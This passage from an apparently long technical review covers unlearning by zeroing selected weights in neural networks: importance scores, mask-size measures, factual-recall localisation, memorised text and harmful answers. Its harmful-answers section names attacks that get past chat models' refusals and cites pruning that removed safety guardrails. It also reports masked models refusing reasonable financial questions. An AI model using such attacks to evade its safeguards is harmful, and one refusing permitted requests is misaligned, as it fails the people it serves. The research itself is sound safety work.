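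where F_forget and F_all are its Fisher scores on the forget set and on all the training data. It then shrinks the weight instead of zeroing it, multiplying it by λ·F_all / F_forget, or by 1 if that is smaller. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight of 0.5 that scores 20 times higher on the forget set shrinks to 0.025, while one that scores 5 times higher keeps its value. Foster and colleagues preferred this to a binary mask, which treats a weight just above the threshold like one far above it. The developer can compute F_all once, store it and discard the training data.

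Forgetting the "rocket" class in a set of 100 image classes changed 1.7 percent of the weights. In a network called ResNet18, accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9 percent to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3 to 74.5 percent. A network retrained without rockets scored 72.8 percent on the other classes. The edited network matched the retrained one less closely when rockets were only one part of a broader vehicle class. The retrained network still classified 10.7 percent of rockets correctly because they resemble other vehicles, while the edited one classified 2.2 percent correctly. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (2024), by the same researchers, replaces the Fisher score with one that is based on the size of the model's output and doesn't require labelled data.

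Wanda, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, designed for compression, needs only a forward pass. For the weight from input j to output i, the score is

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ|·‖Xⱼ‖₂,

where ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over all the tokens in a sample of text. In large language models a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the rest. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 100 scores 10, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores 0.5, although ranking by weight size alone would put the second first. Sun and colleagues compare weights only with others that feed the same output, and remove an equal share from each group. When they zeroed half the weights in the main layers of LLaMA-7B, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0 to 54.2 percent, compared with 46.9 percent when they chose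 weights by size.

For a single weight, the Wanda score is the exact size of the change in the layer's output when that weight is zeroed. But it doesn't account for whether that output affects the answer, which is what d measures. *Wanda++* (2025) cites evidence that gradients still add useful information, even for compression. *ConceptPrune* (2024) reverses the method to remove concepts from image generators, zeroing the weights with the highest scores for each output instead of the lowest. A high score on the forget set isn't enough to justify zeroing a weight, because a weight on a very large input will score highly on almost any text.

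The last score in the table, from *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is the activation before a weight multiplied by the activation after it. It favours connections between two units that are both active, even if those units don't affect the answer.

### Set difference

A weight can score highly on the forget set because every task needs it. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, an account of the MUDMAN project, gives an example from gradient-based unlearning. Making a model forget that Paris is the capital of France also made it forget that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75 percent as strongly. The model seemed to be losing the meaning of "capital". A score based on the French fact alone would probably also pick out weights that handle this word.

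Set difference removes such weights from the mask by scoring them on the retain set as well. Wei and colleagues used it in 2024 to look for weights that matter for a chat model's safety behaviour, and Orgad and colleagues used it for harmful answers. Suppose that a model has ten weights with these scores:

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
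| Forget set, w·g | −0.90 | −0.70 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Retain set, ∣w·g∣ | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

1. Rank the weights on the forget set, most negative first, and take the top share q. With q = 40 percent, these are weights 1, 2, 3 and 4.
2. Rank the weights on the retain set, largest first, and take the top share p. With p = 30 percent, these are weights 1, 6 and 4.
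3. Remove the second group from the first. This leaves weights 2 and 3, which the mask zeroes.
4. Test the masked model on held-out examples of both kinds, and repeat with other values of p and q.

To first order, zeroing weights 2 and 3 should raise the forget-set loss by 1.1. If step 1 used absolute scores, weight 10 would replace weight 4 in the top four and end up in the mask. Zeroing weight 10 should lower the forget-set loss by 0.6, so the predicted rise would shrink to 0.5. Raising p to 60 percent would protect weight 3 and leave only weight 2 to be zeroed.

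Weight 1 matters most for the forget set, but the method zeroes it only if p is below 10 percent, because it also matters most for the retain set. If a capability depends mainly on weights like this one, no choice of p and q will disable it without harming performance on the retain set. A ratio rule like the one in selective synaptic dampening has a different weakness. Here it would rank weight 5, with a ratio of 5, above weight 3, with a ratio of 4, although zeroing weight 5 should have only a quarter of the effect.

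Orgad and colleagues scored weights on 412 harmful examples and 412 ordinary ones, and kept another 100 harmful examples for choosing p and q. They rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1 and used accuracy on trivia questions as a stand-in for general ability. Among the settings that brought harmfulness below 0.1, they chose the one with the highest accuracy. If no setting did, they chose the least harmful one that lost at most 10 percent of the original accuracy.

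### Neurons, weights and backpropagation

Sondej and colleagues compared ways of choosing what to ablate in a very small language model, Pythia-14m. They tried to make it forget how to write Python code while preserving its performance on Wikipedia text. In general, they judged methods by how high the loss on Python remained after a fixed amount of retraining, and rejected any run that raised the loss on Wikipedia text too much.

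Sondej and colleagues compared two methods. One ablated the MLP neurons that were most active on Python and least active on the retain set, and the other ablated single weights according to activation relevance. They found the second "dramatically better", but give no figures, and concluded that neurons are too coarse a target. Bayazit and colleagues similarly found that neuron masks did more damage to other facts. Backpropagation was better still at finding where to intervene.

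This last result doesn't show that ranking weights by w·g and zeroing the top ones would beat activation relevance. Unlearning by backpropagation changes weights in many small steps and computes new gradients as it goes, so it differs from ablation in both how it chooses weights and how it changes them. Recomputing the gradients seems to matter. When Sondej and colleagues computed the forget-set gradients once, on the original model, and reused them, unlearning at first worked about as well as their full method but later fell behind, apparently because the stored gradients no longer matched the changed model. An importance score is also based on the model before the edit, so it may become less accurate as a mask zeroes more weights.

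### Scores or learned masks?

Scoring weights takes much less compute than learning a mask. Orgad and colleagues needed gradients for only 824 examples, plus a test of each setting of p and q, and applied the method to models with up to 32 billion weights. Bayazit and colleagues' learned masks for GPT-2 small took 40,000 training steps. Once the scores exist, changing the mask's size requires only a new cut-off, whereas a learned mask usually needs a new training run with a different size penalty.

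One advantage of learning a mask is that interactions between weights affect the result, because training measures the loss with many weights zeroed at once. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters in a related problem, finding the connections between model components that a task needs. It compares learned masks with attribution patching, which applies a first-order estimate to activations instead of weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ...". When the search kept only a few connections, attribution patching discarded attention heads that work together to produce the right name. Gu and colleagues then used the attribution scores only to narrow down the candidate connections, and trained a mask over those that remained. This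 kept these heads and was 46 percent faster than the baseline methods, with no loss of faithfulness to the full model. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction to the scores.

Importance scores are less likely to overfit than learned masks, because set difference tunes only two numbers against held-out data, while a learned mask adjusts a separate score for every weight. Importance scores still depend on the examples used to compute them. In image classifiers, *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) found a correlation of about 96 percent between exact ablation scores from training data and from test data, but a forget set of a dozen facts gives a much smaller sample. Orgad and colleagues found that 412 ordinary examples worked better than 128, and that adding more made no meaningful difference. Their scores were also much more effective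 when they left out the markup that normally separates a user's messages from the model's replies. They suspect that including the markup made the scores pick out weights that process the chat format instead of weights that help write harmful answers.

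## How is the size of an edit measured, and is a smaller edit more precise?

Researchers usually report how many weights their mask zeroes, but a small number doesn't establish that the edit is precise. Different measures of size can rank the same edits in opposite orders. And even if zeroing 0.001 percent of a model's weights appears to disable one capability and leave the rest intact, the mask may be that small because it blocks only one way of asking for the knowledge.

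### Count, share, norm and rank

The simplest measure is the number of weights that the mask zeroes. This number can be expressed as a share of all the weights in the model or as a share of the weights the edit could change. The second share is often much larger. One mask that Guo and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-9B, a language model with about 9 billion weights, zeroed 6.2 million of them. That is about 0.07 percent of the model, but 0.55 percent of the weights in the layers they confined the mask to.

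Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Bayazit and colleagues' masks zeroed 1.4 percent of the weights they considered in GPT-2 small, or roughly 600,000 weights. Orgad and colleagues zeroed at most 0.001 percent, or 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. The percentages differ by a factor of 1,400 and the counts by a factor of about 7.5.

Two edits that change the same number of weights can also differ greatly in how finely they select them. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) sets a limit of 30 percent of a network's parameters but selects whole neurons, taking the highest-scoring ones until their weights add up to the limit. An MLP neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536 weights, so a limit of 1.5 million weights allows about 1,000 whole neurons, or any 1.5 million weights if the mask can choose them one by one.

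Counting also treats a large weight like a tiny one. The L2 norm of the change,

‖θ′ − θ‖₂ = √Σᵢ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)²,

takes account of how far each weight moves from its old value θ to its new value θ′. Zeroing a weight moves it by its own size, so zeroing one weight of 0.5 is a bigger edit by this measure than zeroing 100 weights of 0.01, which gives a norm of 0.1.

Rank measures how complicated a change to a matrix is. A change has rank one if it equals a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Such a change can alter all million entries of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, although 2,000 numbers are enough to describe it. A well-known method by Meng and colleagues edits facts by making rank-one changes to MLP layers. The table compares three edits to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose weights are all 0.1, for simplicity.

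| Edit | Weights changed | Norm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero one whole column | 1,000 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Zero 1,000 scattered weights, one in each row and column | 1,000 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| Add 0.001 to every weight | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1 |

The last edit is by far the largest by count and the smallest by norm. The first two edits have the same count and norm, but their ranks are at opposite extremes.

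None of these measures shows how much of a change is needed for its effect. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that methods for replacing one fact with another all depend on the same subset of weights for the edit to persist. Its method trains a single mask over many edited models to zero as few of the edited weights as possible while restoring the original facts. If an edit depends on only a few weights, the number of weights it changed overstates its effective size.

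### The curve of forgetting against size

The size of an edit means little without its effect. The usual way to relate the two is to train one mask, whose entries can lie between zero and one, and then round it at many thresholds. A strict threshold zeroes only the weights whose mask entries training pushed closest to zero, and a looser one zeroes more. Plotting accuracy on the forget set against the number of zeroed weights gives a curve that normally falls as more weights are zeroed.

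Parameter efficiency is how much of the intended effect an edit achieves for its size, at a stated cost to the retain set. One way to express it is as the smallest mask that meets two conditions at once:

N(a, r) = min{k : A_forget(k) ≤ a and A_retain(k) ≥ r},

where A_forget(k) and A_retain(k) are the model's accuracies with k weights zeroed. Leaving out the second condition would reward damage. Suppose that two methods each zero a million weights. The first cuts forget accuracy to 10 percent and retain accuracy to 80 percent, while the second cuts them to 30 and 97 percent. The first looks more efficient. But if the model must keep a retain accuracy of 95 percent, the first method may have to shrink its mask until forget accuracy is back at 50 percent, and then the second method is clearly better.

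This happens with real unlearning methods. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, compared gradient ascent with a later method, negative preference optimisation. Gradient ascent removed more of the target data and negative preference optimisation kept more of everything else, so neither was plainly better. They then mixed each unlearned model with the original,

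θ_mix = (1 − α)θ + αθ′,

and adjusted α until both models performed about equally well on the data they were supposed to keep. At that point negative preference optimisation had removed more. *GRU* (2025) uses the same calibration to compare methods at fixed levels of retention, such as 85, 90 and 95 percent.

Applying this mixing to an ablation mask gives each zeroed weight back a fraction 1 − α of its old value, so with α = 0.5, a weight that was originally 0.4 becomes 0.2. This halves the norm of the edit but leaves the number of changed weights the same. Moving the threshold is a more natural way to adjust a mask, because every weight is still either kept or zeroed.

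Wang and colleagues also changed how they scored forgetting. Their preferred measure, extraction strength, depends on how much of an answer the model needs before it completes the rest correctly. If it needs the first 30 percent of the words, the score is about 0.7. They chose this measure from five candidates because its scores before attacks such as brief retraining were the most consistently related to its scores afterward. A curve based on plain accuracy can reach zero while the model still needs only a small hint to complete the answer.

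Comparisons between masks also need everything else held constant. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) compares an update mask chosen by gradients with a random mask of the same size and with no mask, keeping the learning rate, number of training passes and retain term the same. Any difference in the outcome must then come from the choice of weights.

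Rounding one trained mask at many thresholds saves a lot of computing, but it doesn't find the best mask of each size. Suppose a fact reaches the output through two parallel weights, a = b = 0.5, whose sum then passes through a third weight, c = 1, which also contributes slightly to other answers. A search that can zero two weights should choose a and b, which removes the fact without affecting those other answers. If the threshold is then tightened so that only one weight is zeroed, that weight will be a or b, and half the signal will still get through. Zeroing c instead would block the fact completely and change other answers only slightly, but the search ranked c below a and b. The resulting curve can therefore understate how effective small masks can be, and the error may be larger for some methods than for others.

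### Sports, athletes and two ways to choose components

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., ICML 2025) is the most direct test of whether smaller masks are better. It uses masks of equal size to compare different parts of a model and find which ones should be edited to remove a fact.

They built on earlier research that divides factual recall into two stages. In the first, fact lookup, the model reads an athlete's name, and MLP layers in the early and middle part of the network add information about the athlete, including their sport, to the internal representation of the name. In the second, extraction, later attention heads and MLP layers move the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into the next word.

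Output-tracing localization chooses components by their effect on the model's output. Guo and colleagues tried two versions, causal tracing and attribution patching. Causal tracing corrupts the prompt so that the model fails, then restores the original activity of one component at a time and measures how far this moves the output back toward the correct answer. Attribution patching estimates such effects from gradients.

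Fact-lookup localization instead targets the MLP layers that add the subject's attributes. For the athletes, Guo and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the sport from the model's internal activity after each layer. They selected the layers in which the probes' accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They left out some attention heads that also affected how the model represented the sport, because those heads could have had other functions.

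The second dataset, CounterFact, holds many kinds of facts, so a probe had no short list of answers to choose from. For this dataset, they first looked for the heads and MLP layers that directly changed the output, which they called the extraction mechanism. They then looked for the MLP layers that most affected the answer through that mechanism. In Gemma-2-9B, they found 11 of these lookup layers: 3 to 5, 7 to 10 and 14 to 17.

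The controls were randomly chosen components, all the MLP layers, and the whole model. The output-tracing, fact-lookup and random selections all contained the same number of weights.

The sports dataset covers 1,567 athletes in basketball, baseball and football. In one task, the model had to forget the sport of every basketball player. In another, it had to forget the sports of a fixed group of 16 or 64 athletes, or learn different ones. In a third, it had to replace 16 or 64 CounterFact answers with false ones. Each edit used one form of prompt, such as "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". The decisive test used a different form, a multiple-choice question that offered football, baseball, basketball and golf. A model that has lost the fact should fail on both forms of prompt.

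### The smallest masks failed the second test

Guo and colleagues' masks zeroed individual weights within the chosen components and changed nothing else. Their loss had the same four terms as Bayazit and colleagues' loss, but the retain and ordinary-text terms measured prediction error instead of distance from the original model's predictions. For the sports tasks, the forget term had a multiplier of 0.3, the retain and ordinary-text terms each had a multiplier of 1, and the size penalty was 0.0000001 per unit of mask. Training took 50 steps of 150 examples each, far fewer than Bayazit and colleagues used, and each step clipped the mask entries to the range from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues then rounded each mask at a range of thresholds and tested the model at every resulting mask size.

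On the original prompt, the mask could remove the basketball facts under every localization while the model kept the others. The masks confined by causal tracing and attribution patching needed the fewest weights to bring accuracy on the basketball facts to zero, far fewer than the fact-lookup mask. Judged on this prompt alone, these two output-tracing methods would have been the more parameter-efficient choice.

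The result reversed on multiple-choice questions. Only the forgetting caused by the fact-lookup mask carried over to them, while models with output-tracing masks could still pick the right sport. The fact-lookup mask also gave the best trade-off between forgetting on these questions and accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark used to check general ability.

For the group of individual athletes, the causal-tracing mask again cut accuracy on the original prompt to zero, while the fact-lookup mask and the unrestricted mask cut it to about 33 percent. Random guessing among the three sports would also be right a third of the time. To score zero, a model must either still contain some information about the right answer and avoid giving it, or have stopped naming these sports after such prompts. On the multiple-choice questions, only the fact-lookup mask generalised completely.

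The CounterFact results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Masks of all sizes made little difference to MMLU, so Guo and colleagues compared forgetting with accuracy on the facts the model should have kept. The fact-lookup mask gave the best trade-off. They found no significant differences on reworded prompts or closely related facts.

Guo, Syed and colleagues conclude that editing the lookup layers is more parameter-efficient. That is true if the aim is to make the model fail in both formats, but not if the aim is only to stop it from completing the original sentence. Their earlier workshop paper, *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (2024), states the trade-off more plainly. When automated methods chose the components, unlearning took smaller edits but was much less robust. The edits were probably smaller because many facts pass through the same few extraction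 components on the way to the output.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Each localization's curve comes from rounding a trained mask, which has the weakness described above. The loss multipliers also appear to have been the same for every localization, and Bayazit and colleagues found that changing them could alter a mask's effect many hundredfold. In their fine-tuning experiments, however, Guo and colleagues searched for learning rates separately for fact lookup, causal tracing and the whole model. When they edited 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-7B by training the whole model, accuracy on the other facts was 98.8 percent at one learning rate and 9.4 percent at another.

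### Fine-tuning the same components

Most of the evidence in *Mechanistic Unlearning* comes from fine-tuning, where the localization serves as a mask that selects which whole components are updated. The table gives Gemma-7B's accuracy after fine-tuning to forget all the basketball players. Chance accuracy on the multiple-choice questions is 25 percent.

| Components trained | Basketball, original prompt | Other athletes | Basketball, multiple choice | MMLU |
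|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.110 | 0.613 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.985 | 0.196 | 0.595 |
| All MLP layers | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.279 | 0.606 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.767 | 0.602 |
| Random | 0.952 | 0.980 | 0.822 | 0.612 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 0.611 |

The fairest comparison is between fact lookup and attribution patching. Training the components chosen by either method removed the facts on the original prompt and preserved the facts about other athletes almost perfectly. But the attribution patching model still answered 77 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 11 percent for the fact lookup model. The figure for causal tracing is harder to interpret, because that model could still complete a fifth of the original prompts. Training random components removed almost none of the facts.

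Training all the MLP layers, or the whole model, also brought multiple-choice accuracy down to around chance or below, so much of the benefit of fact-lookup localization is available without knowing where the lookup happens. Localization lowers the multiple-choice score somewhat further and does less damage elsewhere. The difference in damage was larger in the first version of the paper, which also replaced the sports of 16 athletes with golf. In that version, accuracy on the remaining athletes was 97.0 percent with fact-lookup localization and 89.0 percent when training changed the whole model. MMLU accuracy was 61.1 percent and 57.3 percent, respectively.

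The task also matters. For 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-2-9B, every localization brought accuracy on the original prompts to zero, but multiple-choice accuracy was 29.5 percent with fact lookup, 48.1 with causal tracing and 94.4 with attribution patching. In that model, causal tracing happened to select about a third of the weights in the lookup layers, and attribution patching only a tenth. That could explain why causal tracing lowered multiple-choice accuracy so much more than attribution patching, and it fits the idea that editing the lookup layers makes the difference. But when Guo and colleagues taught three models to answer "golf" for a whole sport, most localizations performed about equally well, and fact lookup was only slightly better on the multiple-choice questions.

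To test whether retraining would bring the facts back, they next split the edited athletes in half, retrained the model on the correct sports for one half, and tested it on the other. Averaged over the three models, this recovered about 20 percent of the forgotten facts after edits to the lookup layers, compared with as much as 63 percent after edits guided by causal tracing. Only causal tracing did poorly, since editing the whole model, all the MLP layers, or randomly chosen components was competitive with editing the lookup layers.

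This relearning test works only when the facts are independent. A model that has relearned the sport of half of the basketball players can infer that the other half play basketball too, and every edited model regained full accuracy on those facts. For the CounterFact edits, by contrast, retraining on half of the facts recovered at most 7 percent of the rest, whichever components had been edited.

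Probes gave similar results. Guo and colleagues trained them on athletes whose sports had not been edited, then applied them to athletes whose sports had. After edits guided by output tracing, probes on the early layers still found the original sport almost 100 percent of the time, although the model no longer named it. The probes found the original sport least often after edits to the lookup layers. This test favors fact lookup, because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the lookup layers, and training those layers to give a different answer is likely to change what a probe can read from them. In Gemma-2-9B, editing the whole model, all the MLP layers or random MLP layers did about as well as editing the lookup layers.

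These relearning and probing results all concern fine-tuned models. Guo and colleagues tested their masked models with different prompts and on retained abilities, but report no attempt to retrain them. In their plain-language summary, they say the resistance to recovery comes from fine-tuning the lookup components. The figures of 20 and 63 percent don't apply to masks, because a mask can only delete connections, whereas fine-tuning can write a new answer into a layer.

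### Which weights did the masks zero?

Guo and colleagues also used the masks to test their explanation for the weakness of output tracing. They think it leads to edits in the extraction mechanism instead of the lookup layers. They trained masks on 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-2-9B and rounded each mask so that it zeroed about 6 million weights. They then calculated the fraction of each mechanism's weights that the mask zeroed.

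But a mask can zero weights only in the components it covers, and the masks cover very different components. Attribution patching had selected 6 of the 10 extraction MLP layers and only 1 of the 11 lookup layers. The last column of the table therefore divides the same counts by the number of weights the mask could have zeroed. Guo and colleagues report both numbers but not this ratio, which is calculated here from their figures.

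| Mask confined by | Mechanism | Weights zeroed | Share of the whole mechanism | Share of what the mask could zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Extraction heads | 165,300 | 0.60% | 1.20% |
| | Extraction MLPs | 1,479,877 | 0.14% | 0.24% |
| | Fact lookup | 1,385,198 | 0.12% | 1.35% |
| Causal tracing | Extraction heads | 30,828 | 0.11% | 0.37% |
| | Extraction MLPs | 1,491,040 | 0.15% | 0.48% |
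| | Fact lookup | 1,424,059 | 0.13% | 0.35% |
| Nothing (whole model) | Extraction heads | 358,918 | 1.31% | 1.31% |
| | Extraction MLPs | 1,198,211 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| | Fact lookup | 1,174,939 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

For attribution patching, the ranking of the lookup and extraction MLP weights reverses when the share zeroed is calculated from only the weights the mask could zero, instead of all weights. The mask zeroed 0.12 percent of all lookup weights and 0.14 percent of all extraction MLP weights. Of the weights it could zero, it zeroed 1.35 percent in the lookup group and 0.24 percent in the extraction group, because training concentrated on the one lookup layer it could edit. For causal tracing, the ranking is the same under both measures.

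Dividing by the whole mechanism estimates how much of it the edit damaged, which matters if ten intact lookup layers can still supply the fact. Dividing by the available weights estimates which kind of weight the search tended to select. Guo and colleagues' explanation can still be correct despite the reversal, because attribution patching had excluded most lookup layers before mask training began. But the low share of lookup weights then reflects that earlier exclusion, and isn't evidence that mask training itself tended to select extraction weights.

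The unrestricted mask avoids this problem because it could zero any weight. It zeroed a share of the weights in the extraction heads more than ten times as large as in either group of MLP layers, but the shares in those two groups were nearly equal. A mask confined to all the MLP layers zeroed a slightly larger share of the lookup weights (0.15 percent) than of the extraction weights (0.13 percent). So the concentration on extraction is clear only for the attention heads, which contain few weights. About half of the weights in each of these masks also lay outside all three mechanisms, and the counts don't show what those weights do.

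### Small edits and lasting ones

Even an edit that is small by every measure may be easy to undo. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget particular training examples, then fine-tuned the classifiers on only the retain set, which excludes those examples. Accuracy on the forgotten examples rose from about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. Accuracy stayed at 50 percent for a model retrained from scratch without those examples.

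Two properties of the weights predicted how well a model would resist this recovery. One was the L2 distance from the original model, as more distant models resisted better. The other was whether the error stays low all along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights. If it does, the weights can return by a short path without passing through high error. These experiments didn't use ablation masks or language models, but they give a reason to expect that a mask that barely changes the weights will be easy to reverse.

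Distance isn't a sufficient guide either. Cheng and Amiri (2026) found in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* that models joined by paths of low error can still differ substantially on measures of privacy. A large edit is also no improvement if it damages performance on the retain set. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* found that selective methods were more reliably robust to retraining, but it uses "selective" for methods that avoid disrupting the abilities the model should keep, and these can still change many weights.

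There may also be a minimum number of weights in which a model can store a given body of facts. When Boglioni and colleagues wrote the details of invented people into chosen weights, they wanted the smallest possible set, because a smaller set gives a more precise target for localization. With 1 or 2 percent of the eligible weights, neither their 1-billion-weight model nor their 7-billion-weight model memorised the details well enough to use. With 5 percent, both did, though less well than with unrestricted training. This limit applies to writing facts, and far fewer weights may be enough to stop a model from stating them.

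## Which capabilities have been disabled by zeroing a small set of weights?

Researchers have used small masks to stop language models from reciting memorised text, answering harmful requests and solving maths problems. But zeroing even one weight can cripple a model's general functioning if it is one of the "super weights" that Yu and colleagues described in 2025 (cited by Orgad and colleagues). A model damaged this way would pass almost any test of forgetting, so for each result below, what the model could still do afterwards matters as much as what it lost.

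### Memorised text

Language models can recite some passages from their training data word for word, which is a problem if the passages are private or under copyright. In *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) compared 17 ways to prevent this. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its opening, reproduced the rest exactly.

Their best method, BalancedSubnet, learns an ablation mask with the straight-through estimator, as Bayazit and colleagues did for facts. It has no size penalty. The researcher fixes the number of weights to zero in advance, and the mask zeroes those with the highest scores in each layer. Training minimises

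L = λL_other − (1 − λ)L_memorised,

which rewards a low error on other text and a high error on the memorised passages. In small test models, Sakarvadia and colleagues tried masks that zeroed anywhere from 0.001 to 30 percent of the weights, and kept the size that gave the best balance.

With BalancedSubnet, Pythia-6.9B recited 6.5 percent of the test passages, down from 89.3 percent, and its perplexity on other text rose from 19.5 to 22.7. In the 2.8-billion-weight version, recitation fell from 53.5 to 9.1 percent and perplexity rose from 22.0 to 23.0. Masks trained without the L_other term stopped about as much recitation but raised perplexity to about 30 in both models.

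The test of memorisation is easy to pass, because a model that changes one word of a passage no longer counts as reciting it. Masking also had no advantage in precision over ordinary training. In a four-layer language model that had memorised deliberately corrupted passages, further training on clean text ended the recitation and lowered perplexity from 56.9 to 51.7. Masking with BalancedSubnet also ended the recitation, with perplexity at 57.2, but it took about a minute and a half, compared with an hour for the training.

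BalancedSubnet needs a list of passages to forget. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used the curvature of the loss instead. A memorised passage makes the loss curve sharply in some direction, but the direction differs from passage to passage. If each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 in a direction where the others have none, the average curvature in each of those directions is only 0.1. A direction in which every passage has a curvature of 1 still averages 1. Memorised text should therefore depend more on directions with low average curvature.

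Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens. They then rewrote each MLP matrix W in terms of these directions and applied a keep mask M there:

W′ = U_G(M ⊙ (U_GᵀWU_A))U_Aᵀ.

The columns of U_A are directions in the layer's input, and those of U_G are directions in the gradient at its output. The mask M keeps the pairs of input and gradient directions with the most curvature and zeroes the rest. Because M is applied in these rotated coordinates, zeroing one entry usually changes every weight in the original matrix.

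In OLMo-2-7B, an openly documented model, the edit suppressed a chosen set of passages about as well as BalancedSubnet. It also suppressed far more memorised text outside that set, and perplexity stayed lower. But the model consistently got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, which perplexity alone would not have revealed. It could still look up facts in a supplied text and reason logically. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall, like recitation, depend on directions that few inputs use.

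### Harmful answers

Others had already used pruning to change what language models do. Orgad and colleagues cite two examples from 2024: Pochinkov and Schoots's *Dissecting Language Models*, which proposed unlearning by "selective pruning", and the study by Wei and colleagues that had used set difference on safety behaviour. According to Orgad and colleagues, such studies removed memorised content, unwanted abilities and safety guardrails. Orgad and colleagues wanted to find out whether producing harmful answers depends on weights that the model's other abilities don't need.

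Their method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), combines the signed first-order score with set difference. They applied it to the chat models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They scored the weights using harmful answers that each model gave after they disabled its refusals. They then tested the masked models on five kinds of harmful request from a separate dataset.

Chat models normally refuse harmful requests, so a masked model might look harmless only because it refuses more often. To account for this, Orgad and colleagues used eight attacks designed to get past refusals. A classifier rated each answer from 0 to 1, and an answer scored highly only if it complied and gave specific, relevant information.

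Setting at most 0.001 percent of the weights to zero reduced harmfulness under every kind of attack, but by very different amounts. Under an attack that combined two methods of preventing refusal, Llama's harmfulness score on requests not used to tune the mask fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The masked Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B) on those requests, while the intact Qwen models had scored about 0.65 on the requests used for tuning. An attack that combined translation with instructions to comply lost more than 99 percent of its effect on all three models. When the attack was ordinary training on harmless data, the mask reduced harmfulness by 88 percent in Llama but by only 32 percent in the 32B Qwen model. Under an attack that used very long prompts, the masked Llama was no less harmful than the intact one at some prompt lengths.

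The masked models usually refused when they still could. When their refusals were disabled, they often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

For Llama, Orgad and colleagues started with the 0.004 percent of weights that most supported harmful answers, then removed those that also ranked in the top 0.07 percent for ordinary tasks. The final mask held at most about 0.001 percent of the weights, so most of the original candidates must have been important for ordinary tasks too. Zeroing the remaining weights was still enough to disrupt harmful answers.

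### What else changed?

The masked models kept most of their general ability. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68 to 64 percent in Llama and from 69 to 65 percent in Qwen-14B, and average accuracy on a set of reasoning and reading tasks fell by 4 or 5 points. The largest losses were in following instructions, partly because the models had become too cautious and refused reasonable requests.

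Orgad and colleagues suspected that standard benchmarks would miss damage to capabilities close to the target, so they wrote harmless questions about financial advice, a subject where models also learn to refuse some requests. Llama's refusal rate on these questions rose from 2 to 70 percent. The Qwen models still answered but often apologised first. The 14B model did so in 73 percent of cases, compared with none before.

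As a control, they zeroed random weights. Each random mask took as many weights from each matrix as the original mask did, with nearly the same distribution of sizes, but included none of the same weights. These masks changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. That rules out the number and size of the zeroed weights as the explanation. But the control is fairly weak, since most individual weights in a large model make little difference.

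A stricter control left the top-ranked weights alone and zeroed about the same number from the next group in the ranking. This reduced harmfulness, but consistently less than the original mask did. The two masks performed similarly under a milder attack and differed more under the combined one. In Llama the difference was modest, and zeroing the next-ranked weights damaged instruction following more. Importance for harmful answers therefore seems to decline gradually through the ranking, with no sharp boundary.

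Orgad and colleagues got a different result when they used the same method to try to remove factual recall, measured with 1,000 trivia questions. At every mask size, accuracy on trivia and the ability to give harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. They conclude that separability depends on the capability and isn't an artifact of the method.

A simpler explanation may account for some of this asymmetry. Damage to factual recall should also lower the harmfulness score, because a useful harmful answer needs facts and the classifier gives higher scores to specific information, whereas answering trivia doesn't require an ability to help with malware. The experiment concerns factual recall as a whole, so it doesn't contradict Bayazit and colleagues' success with small groups of facts.

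### Do different harms share weights?

Orgad and colleagues next chose weights using only one type of harm and tested the mask on another. To keep the types separate, they removed examples that belonged to both, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. A mask chosen from malware requests also substantially reduced hate speech, sexual content and instructions for physical harm, and almost every other pairing gave a similar result. The masks for different harms also shared many weights with each other but almost none with a mask for trivia questions.

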